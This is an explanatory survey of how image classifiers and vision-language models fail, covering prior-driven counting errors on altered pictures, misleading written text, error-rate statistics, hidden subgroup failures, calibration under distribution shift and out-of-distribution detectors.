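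Among these 17 classifiers, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often. Adversarial training only controls how a classifier labels images very close to its training images, and these generated images could be far from any of them. The study included no ordinary classifiers, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training had made the robust ones agree with people more often. Earlier experiments with digits and CIFAR-10 images suggest that it can, since people tended to agree with the robust classifier when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

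## Do vision-language models report what they see or what they expect?

A classifier can only choose from its list of labels, but a vision-language model can answer almost any question about a picture. Its answer may not come from the picture, though. If a user asks how many legs a dog has, the model can count the legs in the photograph or rely on knowing that dogs have four. Both methods give the right answer for nearly every dog, so researchers use altered pictures to find out which one a model is using. Leading models from 2025 were almost always wrong when asked to count the legs of an animal with an extra leg. In a 2026 test, 16 models still got about half of a similar set of pictures wrong, while people got nearly all of them right.

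### How a picture becomes an answer

A vision-language model usually joins two networks. An image encoder divides the picture into a grid and turns each part into a list of numbers. A language model, trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, takes these numbers together with the user's question and writes the answer. According to *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), engineers either train the language model on text alone and attach the encoder later, or train on text and images together. Either way, the language model learns facts about the world, such as how many legs a chicken has.

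Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, treat the answer as a mixture of several possible methods. With only two methods, recalling and counting, the formula is

P(answer) = w × P(answer by recalling) + (1 − w) × P(answer by counting)

where w is the weight on recalling. Suppose a model always recalls that peacocks have two legs, counts visible legs correctly 90% of the time, and has a w of 0.7. On ordinary peacocks it is right with a probability of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. If someone edits the picture to add a third leg, only counting gives the right answer, and the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. A test with ordinary pictures would give this model 97% and hide the problem, just as a standard test hides a classifier's reliance on a shortcut.

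### Simple geometry

Expectation can't explain every error. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi et al., 2024) tested four leading models on seven simple tasks with lines, circles and squares, such as counting how often two lines cross. These tasks require almost no knowledge of the world, so the models had little to recall. The models averaged 58.07%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 77.84%, compared with an expected human score of 100%. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not improve the results. The paper takes this as a sign that the models understood the questions but could not read the details from the picture.

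Small models still score poorly on this test. In April 2026, Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a list of published scores, listed Qwen3-VL 8B at 61.9 and GPT-5 Nano at 40.2. Larger models have improved unevenly. On BabyVision, another test of basic visual skills, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.3% at following lines through crossings, while most other models scored zero, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. No model scored above 20.5% at counting blocks in a 3D arrangement, a task people did perfectly.

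The best models now have much less trouble counting things in ordinary pictures. In Roboflow's *Vision Evals*, updated in November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 90.1% of the counting questions correctly and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 86.5%. These scores don't show whether the two models would count correctly in an unusual picture, such as one of a dog with five legs.

### Familiar objects with one detail changed

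Vo, Dang and colleagues made pictures of 91 well-known animals with an extra leg (23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals). They also altered logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. People checked every generated picture and rejected the unclear ones. The researchers then asked the models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

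Five leading models correctly answered every question about unaltered pictures. When the pictures were altered, their average accuracy fell to 17.05%, and to only 2.12% for animals. About 76% of all their answers matched what the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. On yes-or-no questions, such as whether a five-legged animal has four legs, the models were right 25.11% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

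People with limited time also found some of these pictures hard, scoring between about 45% and 96%, so a wrong answer about a crowded game board may not be an unintuitive failure. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by mostly using small numbers. They made 554 pairs of pictures that differed in one countable part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. Twenty-five people saw each picture for a few seconds, and their majority answer was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures.

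Another test, from *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026), covered missing parts, clothing and brain scans as well as counting. Its questions reminded the model of what is usual, which made the test harder.

| Test | Model | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision Language Models are Biased* | Average of five | 100% | 17.05% |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 78.3% | 46.7% |
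| *CounterCount* | Average of 16 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| *CounterCount* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| *CounterCount* | Gemma-4-31B | – | 64.6% |

The tests use different pictures and questions, so the rows don't measure progress exactly. CounterCount also offered four possible answers, which makes guessing easier. Models no longer seem to fail almost completely on altered animals, but they still do much worse than people. Sonnet 5 had the best score of all 16 models on ordinary pictures but scored several points below 50% on altered ones, as we would expect if scores on ordinary pictures partly measure recall.

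In CounterCount, 77% of the models' errors came from giving the usual number of parts for the object. The models gave this number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. Random errors would be spread more evenly over the three wrong answers. The models gave the usual number more often when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when there were extra parts (22% to 36%). A model that inspects machines could therefore do worst at noticing that a part has fallen off.

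### Is the correct answer there but unused?

Vo, Dang and colleagues trained a simple program to read the number of legs from the output of image encoders, and it was right 95.26% of the time, so the encoders had kept the information. This suggests that the error often arises later, when the language model writes the answer. However, the experiment can't have used the five commercial models, because their internal workings are secret.

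Several ways of drawing more attention to the picture have helped, though not by much. Alzahrani and colleagues tried four on altered pictures:

| Change | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some pictures are digitally altered | 4.3 points |
| Letting the model reason before it answers (four models) | 3.8 points |
| Increasing the weight on the relevant parts inside the model (14 models) | 3.3 points |

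The gap between ordinary and altered pictures was 42 points, so each method closed about a tenth of it. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the picture of the parrot is enough to trigger the expected answer. Sun and colleagues found that enlarged or cropped views helped the commercial models they tested but did little for several open ones and sometimes made them worse.

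Worked examples in the prompt had a larger effect. Wang, Wu and colleagues showed models 16 ordinary and altered pictures with correct answers before asking about a new picture. The largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. This fits the mixture formula. If examples lower w from 0.7 to 0.2, the imaginary model's accuracy rises from 27% to 72% on three-legged peacocks and falls from 97% to 92% on ordinary ones. In the real counting task, the largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals and lost 6.3 on ordinary ones.

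Vo, Dang and colleagues had found that examples did not help, and that some models' answers expressed doubt about whether the examples were valid. The two studies used different models and examples, which may explain the disagreement. Smaller models, with 4 or 8 billion weights, gained much less than the largest one, and shuffling the answers in the examples hardly affected them.

*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) uses repeated sampling to argue that perception is not the main obstacle. When three models each had eight tries at every question, the share of questions they answered correctly at least once rose by 15 to 22 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because repeated guessing would also raise that share.

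Suppressing a model's expectations altogether can cause errors, because expectations are usually right. Chen, Hu and Luo (2026), in *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence*, give the example of a model that reports five fingers on a hand with six. Suppose its raw scores are 4 for "five" and 3 for "six", and that expectation alone adds 2 to the score for "five". Subtracting that 2 leaves "five" with 2, so the model correctly answers "six". But a blurred picture of a normal hand might score 3 for "five" and 2 for "six", and the same subtraction would make the model wrongly answer "six". Chen and colleagues therefore adjust the amount they subtract for each picture, and change the answer only if the new scores strongly favour another one. This greatly improved accuracy on altered pictures and largely preserved it on ordinary ones.

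### Failing to see and failing to know

A model can also identify an object correctly but state something false about it. In one example from *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026), a model recognised a pale tussock moth but placed its native range on the east coast of North America instead of in Europe and Asia.

To separate these failures, the researchers gave four models with 7 to 12 billion weights almost 7,000 questions about things in pictures. To check whether a model recognised the thing, they asked if it was, say, a pale tussock moth, then asked the same about three wrong names. The model passed if it answered all four correctly. If it passed but got the original question wrong, they asked that question again with the name included. The table shows the range across the four models.

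| Result | Famous people, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the thing | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognised it, but needed the name to answer correctly | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even with the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

Missing knowledge was usually the most common cause of error. The questions were unusually hard, because the researchers had removed any that one of the models could answer from a blank picture. The recognition check is also rough, because a model may accept the right name without having identified the species precisely enough to answer a question about it.

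The distinction is useful because the failures need different remedies. A sharper photograph won't help a model that has recognised the moth but lacks information about where it lives. When the researchers predicted the type of failure and had GPT-5 supply the matching help, such as the name or a relevant fact, accuracy rose by 31 to 39 points. Supplying facts usually contributed the most to that gain. The study did not use altered objects, so it can't show how many of the errors on five-legged dogs come from poor vision.

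### Written words that override the object

In 2021, Goh and colleagues reported that CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, could label an apple an iPod if someone stuck a note reading "iPod" on the apple. This is probably because words visible in a photograph often match its caption, so reading them helps a network during training. Anyone with a pen can write a misleading note, without the calculation needed to make an invisible change to the pixels.

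Text that isn't false can also strengthen an expectation. When Vo, Dang and colleagues added the subject's name to their altered pictures, such as "Adidas" to a logo with four stripes instead of three, the models' accuracy fell by a further 2 to 6 points.

Newer models differ greatly in how much they rely on text over a picture. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tested this with altered captions for scientific figures. In 95% of cases, Phi-4 Multimodal, a small model, repeated the altered caption instead of reporting what the figure showed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 mostly resisted the altered captions, each scoring 0.89 on a scale where 1 is best, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.74. These scores may not carry over to text within a scene, such as a sign, a label or a note on an apple, because the captions accompanied the figures rather than appearing in them.

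The problem is harder for robots and vehicles because they can't ignore all text. A car has to obey road signs, so its designers need another way to decide which text it should act on, such as checking a sign against a map.

### Small models on devices without a network

A phone, robot or car that has to work without an internet connection needs a model that fits in its own memory. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight with fewer bits or removing parts of the network, or they can build a smaller one from the start. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compares two models that fit on such devices. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has about 7.6 billion weights stored with 4 bits each, and SmolVLM2-500M has about 0.5 billion stored with 16 bits each.

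Erol had GPT-4o sort 100 of each model's wrong answers to questions about photographs into categories. The table leaves out errors about position or number and errors that fit no category.

| Type of error | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SmolVLM2-500M |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a prominent object | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| Right object, wrong detail | 51.9% | 69.4% |
| Plausible answer not based on the picture | 20.4% | 4.2% |

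The larger model seems to rely more on expectation, but the last row compares only 11 errors with 3. GPT-4o also received only the text of the questions and answers, not the pictures.

A clearer difference appeared when Erol asked the models to confirm that an object they had just correctly identified was not in the picture. On one set of photographs, the larger model rejected the false claim 86% of the time, and the smaller one never did. On another set, the figures were 49% and 2%. The smaller model may have overlooked the word "not". If so, asking it "Is there a person in the road?" would be safer than asking it to confirm that there isn't one.

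The study can't show that compression causes these failures, because the two models differ in size, design and number of bits per weight. In one better-controlled test, Erol compared the 4-bit Qwen model with its 16-bit version on 100 blurred pictures. Blur reduced the 4-bit version's correct answers by three and the 16-bit version's by none. That difference is too small to show whether compression causes the failures.

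The larger model's confidence did not help identify its errors. Erol calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answer. It averaged 0.999 over 2,000 questions and was never below 0.9, but only 55.6% of the answers were right. A device set to request human help when confidence fell below 0.9 would not have done so for any of these questions.

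## Why are these failures hard to anticipate?

Engineers normally look for a system's failures by testing it before use. This works for common errors, but a rare one may not appear in any practical number of test images, and a classifier with a high score can still do poorly on a small group of images or on images from a new camera. Intuition doesn't predict these failures very well either, because people tend to expect a machine to struggle with the same images they do.

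### How many clean tests does a low error rate require?

Suppose a classifier has a true error rate of p, and engineers test it on n independent images. It labels each image correctly with probability 1 − p, so the chance of a test with no errors at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a clean test lets the engineers rule out the error rate p with 95% confidence. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

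Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a classifier makes no errors on n test images, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. After 100 images without an error, the true rate could still be 3%. A perfect score on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would only show that the rate is below about 1 in 17,000. To show that it is below one in a million, engineers need about three million images without an error, or about 4.7 million if the classifier makes one error.

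An error rate of one in a million is a reasonable requirement for an alarm system, since a camera that checks one frame per second checks a million frames in less than twelve days. But a classifier with that error rate would pass a test of three million images without an error only 5% of the time. A classifier would need a true error rate of about one in 4.3 million to have an even chance of passing.

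The rule also requires independent trials. Ten photographs of the same fox on the same night are closer to one trial than to ten. In medicine, *More slices, less truth* reports that studies usually find accuracy above 95% when they pick test images at random, and 60% to 90% when the test images come from new patients. *Code-Free Automated Machine-Learning (AutoML) Classification of Curated MRI Images* describes a classifier that made no errors on its test set, but the researchers had no patient identifiers, so they couldn't rule out that the training and test sets contained neighbouring slices of the same scan. If 3,000 test images come from only 30 patients, the limit on the error rate could be nearer to 10% than to 0.1%.

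Finally, the limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose a classifier always mislabels an object that appears in one in 10,000 images. A test with 10,000 images has a 37% chance of not including the object. If the object never appears where the engineers collect their images, they will not find the error no matter how long they test.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

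Suppose every cow in the earlier collection of cows and camels stands on grass, every camel stands on sand, and shape also identifies the animal perfectly. A classifier that uses shape and one that uses the background will both score 100%, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many classifiers that do equally well on held-out images but behave differently on other kinds of images. Which classifier it produces may depend on the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary details such as the network's starting weights.

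They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images, varying only the random choices in its final training on ImageNet. The table shows the average accuracy and standard deviation across copies.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% ± 0.1 | 86.2% ± 0.1 |
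| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% ± 2.4 | 55.5% ± 0.8 |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% ± 0.8 | 46.2% ± 1.9 |
| Strong motion blur | 10.0% ± 0.7 | 51.5% ± 0.8 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% ± 0.2 | 52.0% ± 0.5 |

The copies of the classifier had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varied up to about twenty times as much on distorted ones. A copy's accuracy on ImageNet hardly predicted its accuracy on the distorted images.

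Still, the seed matters much less than the distortion. Pixelation ruined the accuracy of every copy of ResNet-50, and engineers would have found this by testing any copy on pixelated images. Predicting which images a copy will get wrong is harder. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different labels to 50.9% of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because classifiers that are often wrong have more ways to disagree.

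D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system that detects diabetic eye disease. They made ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' performance varied more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images did not explain the difference. Two copies had almost the same calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A company that retrains its classifier may therefore get the same test score but different errors in use, so the old version's record in the field is only partial evidence about the new version.

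### Averages that hide a failing subgroup

A single classifier can also do well on average while failing on one kind of image. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) describes a classifier that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for patients already treated with a chest tube and 0.77 for those without one. Since 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a tube, the overall AUC mostly reflected treated patients. The classifier did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal.

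They also examined a hip-fracture classifier with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 cervical ones (across the neck of the thigh bone). By these figures, the classifier missed about twelve fractures, and more than half of those were cervical, although cervical fractures were only 13% of the total.

The rule of three applies to each subgroup separately. Even if the classifier had found all 38 subtle fractures, it could still miss about 8% of such fractures in general. Small groups can also mislead engineers choosing between versions of a classifier. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) warns that if a group has only two validation images, a version may get both right by luck and be chosen despite doing poorly on new images.

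Doctors can label finer categories before a test, but only the categories they think of. They can also look through a classifier's errors for a pattern, which is how a radiologist noticed the chest-tube problem, but a rare subgroup may produce too few errors for anyone to see a pattern.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also used a program to group images that the network represented similarly. For collapsed lungs, tubes appeared in 17% of the images in the group with many errors and 84% of those in the group with few. On a set of bone X-rays, the same method hardly separated the known subgroups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason such methods can fail. During training, a network learns to ignore differences that don't matter for the label, so images that differ only in how a machine recorded them may end up in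 the same group.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead altered every training image in a fixed way and noted which predictions changed. Predictions changed far more often for images that don't fit a shortcut. Giving these images more weight in training raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8% on a standard bird image test, compared with 85.8% when the true groups were known during training.

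### Does better accuracy carry over to new conditions?

There is good evidence that test scores are more informative than these cases suggest. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar images with that after a distribution shift. Accuracy usually fell, but by a predictable amount. When they plotted one against the other, after stretching both scales with the function Φ⁻¹, the models often lay close to a straight line. The table shows how well the line fitted (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit).

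| Familiar images | Shifted images | R² |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | A newly collected copy of its test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Camera traps, networks pretrained on ImageNet | New camera sites | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, networks trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 |

Longer training, more training images of the same kind and different network designs mostly moved a classifier along the line, not away from it.

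A simplified mathematical model shows how this can happen. Imagine the images of two classes as two clouds of points. A shift brings the centres of the clouds closer together by a factor α, spreads each cloud out by a factor γ, and may also move the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that is a weighted sum of many pixel values, Miller and colleagues proved that

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

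If α / γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar images gets 87.5% on new images, and one with 99% gets 94.8%. The better classifier is still more accurate after the shift, but its error rate rises from 1% to 5.2%.

The proof requires the random direction to be independent of the classifier. The line can disappear if an attacker who knows the classifier chooses the direction, or if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. Adding ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images reduced R² to 0.44, but noise that varied in the same way as real photographs gave 0.93.

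The most worrying exception was a test on breast cancer tissue. Classifiers that were 95% accurate on images from hospitals in their training data had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each kind of classifier's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove this variation, so the random seed wasn't the only cause.

Classifiers that are more accurate on familiar images are sometimes less accurate on shifted ones. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in real datasets. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced it by combining wrong training labels with a misleading cue. In its satellite images, the usual positive relationship returned when training stopped before the classifiers had fitted the wrong labels.

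These results are compatible with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared classifiers with widely different accuracies, and a line can fit such a group very well without correctly ranking classifiers whose scores differ by a tenth of a point. A buyer choosing between the best few products has to compare scores that close. Finding where the line lies for a new hospital or camera site also requires collecting and labeling images there first.

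### What people expect classifiers to get wrong

Mueller (2020), in *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI*, argues that people expect a machine to recognise things as they do. People usually recognise an object when it is rotated, partly hidden or reduced to an outline, so they don't think of these changes as difficult. Labels can strengthen this expectation. ImageNet has more than 100 kinds of dog but no general "dog" category, so a classifier trained on it may call an unfamiliar dog a "Chesapeake Bay Retriever", an answer that would suggest expertise if a person gave it.

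*The Unreasonable Ineptitude of Deep Image Classification Networks* (Mueller, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) compared how well people and six popular classifiers recognized pictures of ten categories of tool under 17 kinds of visual change. None of the changes seriously impaired people, whose few errors were mostly confusions between tools with related functions. Almost every change made nearly every classifier worse, often drastically. People's expectations of the classifiers were closer to human errors than to the classifiers' actual performance. Training on changed pictures helped the classifiers but did not remove the errors.

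Newer classifiers handle altered images much better, so expectations based on human ability may now be less wrong on average. But if the remaining errors still differ from people's, those expectations are still a poor guide to them. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) found that people caught more errors when they saw either a map of the pixels that influenced the classifier or similar example images.

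### Guessing a wrong label and foreseeing a failure

Other experiments suggest that people understand classifiers better than this. For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone showed people 48 of the patterned fooling images that AlexNet labels as objects. Asked to choose between AlexNet's label and a random one from the set, people chose AlexNet's 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they could choose from all 48 labels, 88% of participants matched AlexNet more often than chance.

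The 88% figure is the share of people who matched AlexNet more often than chance, not the share of images on which they matched it. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* points out that a person had to match AlexNet on only two of 48 images to be counted, and that about 45% of blindfolded people would have done so. On average, people matched AlexNet on only 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing.

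How often people agreed with the network also depended on the wrong options they were given. One image showed a glowing orange curve, which a network labelled "volcano". In the reply's experiment, the other options were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit the curve. With four such options per image, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. They chose it 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random.

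Even a perfect score on this task would not show that people can foresee failures. Zhou and Firestone told participants that the machine sometimes "gives surprising answers" and that these images had caused them, so they knew something had gone wrong and only had to work out which label the machine had given. A person supervising a classifier has to notice that an image may cause an error before knowing whether it will.

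*When will AI misclassify?* (2023) comes closer to that task. It used unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong, such as a bird whose shadow makes it look like a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella that resembles a broom. Across five experiments, people could predict which photographs classifiers would get wrong and what the wrong label would be, even when the photographs appeared in a continuous stream. So people can foresee some errors, at least when the object visibly resembles something else. But the difficult photographs were ones that many classifiers consistently get wrong, and people may do worse on errors that only one classifier makes or that depend on a cue people don't notice.

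Errors are also much rarer in use than in an experiment that selects for them. Suppose a person flags 80% of the pictures that a classifier will get wrong, but also flags 20% of those it will get right. If half of the pictures cause errors, 80% of the flags are correct. If only one picture in 1,000 causes an error, about 0.4% of the flags are correct, and the person has flagged a fifth of all the pictures.

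Designers have an even harder task because they must anticipate errors before the system goes into use, without the images that will cause them. After a security system mistakes a bag of crisps for a gun, people can easily look at the bag and search for a resemblance. To foresee that false alarm, someone would have had to think of testing the system on bags of crisps.

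## Can a classifier recognise that an image is unfamiliar?

Since engineers can't foresee every failure, it would help if the system could detect images unlike its training data and then stop or call a person. Out-of-distribution detectors are programs designed to detect such images. They work fairly well on images very unlike the training data, such as close-ups of plants given to a classifier that has no labels for them. They do much worse on unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones, and they can miss errors on familiar objects.

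### Calibration under distribution shift

The simplest alarm is low confidence, which is useful only if confidence falls when the classifier becomes less accurate. To check this, engineers sort test images into groups with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of images in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

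Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.8 on 60% of images, and an average confidence and accuracy of 0.6 on the other 40%. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same number T before applying softmax. Engineers choose the T that gives the best calibration on held-out images. With T = 2, the earlier raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0. The confidence in "cat" falls from 0.867 to 0.665, but the label stays the same.

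Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether classifiers stay calibrated when the images change. They distorted ImageNet pictures in 16 ways, each at five strengths, to make 80 test sets. The table shows how ResNet-50's calibration error varied across these sets.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
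| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network and averaging | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Averaging ten separately trained networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration got worse with stronger distortion for every method. Temperature scaling helped least because a temperature that suits clean images may not suit blurred ones. Averaging the predictions of ten networks worked best, probably because networks that disagree produce a less confident average. On CIFAR-10, five networks gave most of the benefit, while making a single network larger did not help under medium or strong distortion.

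Good calibration also doesn't ensure that a classifier can flag unfamiliar images. If ten labels are equally common, a program that gives each of them 0.1 for every picture is perfectly calibrated, but its output doesn't help the user distinguish one picture from another. And if an object belongs to none of the labels, every answer is wrong, so any high confidence is misplaced. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, then tested them on pictures from a different collection that contained no digits. With most methods, the networks still gave confident answers.

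### Why confidence can rise far from the training data

People might expect a classifier to become less certain as an image moves further from anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the opposite happens in a very common kind of network. These networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The argument has four steps:

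1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. While none of them switches, every raw score is just a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The space of possible images therefore splits into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and the network behaves as a set of weighted sums inside each one.
2. Take almost any image and multiply all its pixel values by a growing number m. A straight line can't leave a region of this shape and come back, and there are only finitely many regions, so the image eventually enters one that it never leaves.
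3. In that last region, each raw score equals m times a fixed number, plus a constant. The label with the largest fixed number pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows in proportion to m.
4. Softmax depends on the differences between raw scores, so the confidence in that label approaches 1.

Suppose the raw scores in the last region are 0.3m for "cat", 0.2m for "dog" and 0.1m for "truck". The confidence in "cat" is 0.37 when m is 1, 0.67 when m is 10 and above 0.9999 when m is 100. Temperature scaling divides all three scores by the same constant, so a constant above 1 slows the rise in confidence but doesn't prevent it.

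The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, whose pixel values have a maximum. But Hein and colleagues found the same effect within the allowed range. They multiplied the pixel values of random noise images until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident, then brought the values back into range. Networks trained on four image collections were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

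### Four kinds of detector

A detector gives each image a score for how unfamiliar it is and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. The usual baseline is the maximum softmax score, which is simply one minus the confidence:

unfamiliarity = 1 − max(p₁, …, pₙ)

A classifier's confidence can't distinguish an image of a real cat with raw scores of 4, 2 and 0 from an image of a toaster with raw scores of −6, −8 and −10, because it is 0.867 for both.

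The energy score also uses the raw scores but keeps their overall size:

energy = −ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

The cat's energy is −4.14 and the toaster's is 5.86, so a detector that flags high energy can tell them apart. However, the largest raw score may keep growing as images get further from the training data. This would lower the energy, and the detector could then rate a very strange image as more familiar than a real cat.

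Other detectors look at the features, the list of numbers that the network computes just before the raw scores. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of them. For each class c, the detector finds the average μ of each feature over the training images, and it also measures how much each feature usually varies within a class, σ. If the features vary independently, the squared distance of a new image from class c is

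d² = ((h₁ − μ₁) / σ₁)² + ((h₂ − μ₂) / σ₂)² + …

where h₁, h₂ and so on are the new image's features. The unfamiliarity score is the distance to the nearest class. A difference of 2 in a feature that usually varies by 0.5 adds 16 to the sum, while the same difference in a feature that varies by 4 adds only 0.25. The full formula, called the Mahalanobis distance, also allows for features that vary together. A relative version subtracts the image's distance from the average of the whole training set, and nearest-neighbour detectors measure the distance to individual training images instead.

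Finally, engineers can change the training itself by adding outliers, which are images that belong to none of the labels. Hein and colleagues minimised

average loss on labelled images + λ × average of ln(highest confidence) on outliers

where λ sets how much the outliers count. The second term is lowest when every label gets the same score. Their outliers were noise and photographs with shuffled pixels, both slightly blurred. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut the average confidence on pictures of house numbers from 0.80 to 0.33. On CIFAR-100, which has photographs of other kinds of object, it stayed at 0.76. The network still classified ordinary test images equally well, so the method cost little, but it gave no protection against unfamiliar objects in ordinary photographs.

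Real photographs make better outliers if they resemble the unfamiliar images the system will receive, but this is hard to ensure when nobody knows what those images will be.

### Results for near and far images

Researchers usually report two numbers. The first, AUROC, is the same measure as the AUC used for the chest X-rays. Here it is the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. The second, the false-positive rate at 95% detection, is more practical. It is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones.

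OpenOOD is a public benchmark that applies the same tests to many detectors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare about 40 methods. For ImageNet classifiers, the benchmark has two "near" collections of unfamiliar images and three "far" ones. The near collections are the ones on which detectors did worst, which aren't necessarily the ones that look most like ImageNet, so the grouping itself partly creates the gap between near and far scores.

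In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested newer detectors on the same collections with three networks. Their own detector measures how much an image would add to the diversity of the training features. The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over the collections in each group.

| Detector | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | Three networks, near | Three networks, far |
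|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax score | 76.0 | 85.2 | 75.4 | 85.9 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 | – | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance (newer version in the last two columns) | 77.0 | 86.4 | 79.3 | 91.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 71.1 | 90.2 | 67.0 | 87.2 |
| ASH, which trims the network's features | 78.2 | 95.7 | 59.3 | 64.0 |
| Vendi novelty score | – | – | 80.7 | 93.7 |

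On near images, the best newer detector beats the simple softmax baseline by only about five points. Results also depend heavily on the network. Of the methods tested on an ordinary ResNet-50, ASH scored best on far images, but its average over three networks, two of them with a different design, was not much better than guessing. An engineer therefore can't assume that a detector that ranks well in a published comparison will work with another classifier.

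The false-positive rates look worse. When set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images, the Vendi detector also wrongly flagged 12.9% of familiar images when the unfamiliar ones came from iNaturalist, a far collection. The rate was 47.1% for NINCO and 76.1% for SSB-hard, the two near collections.

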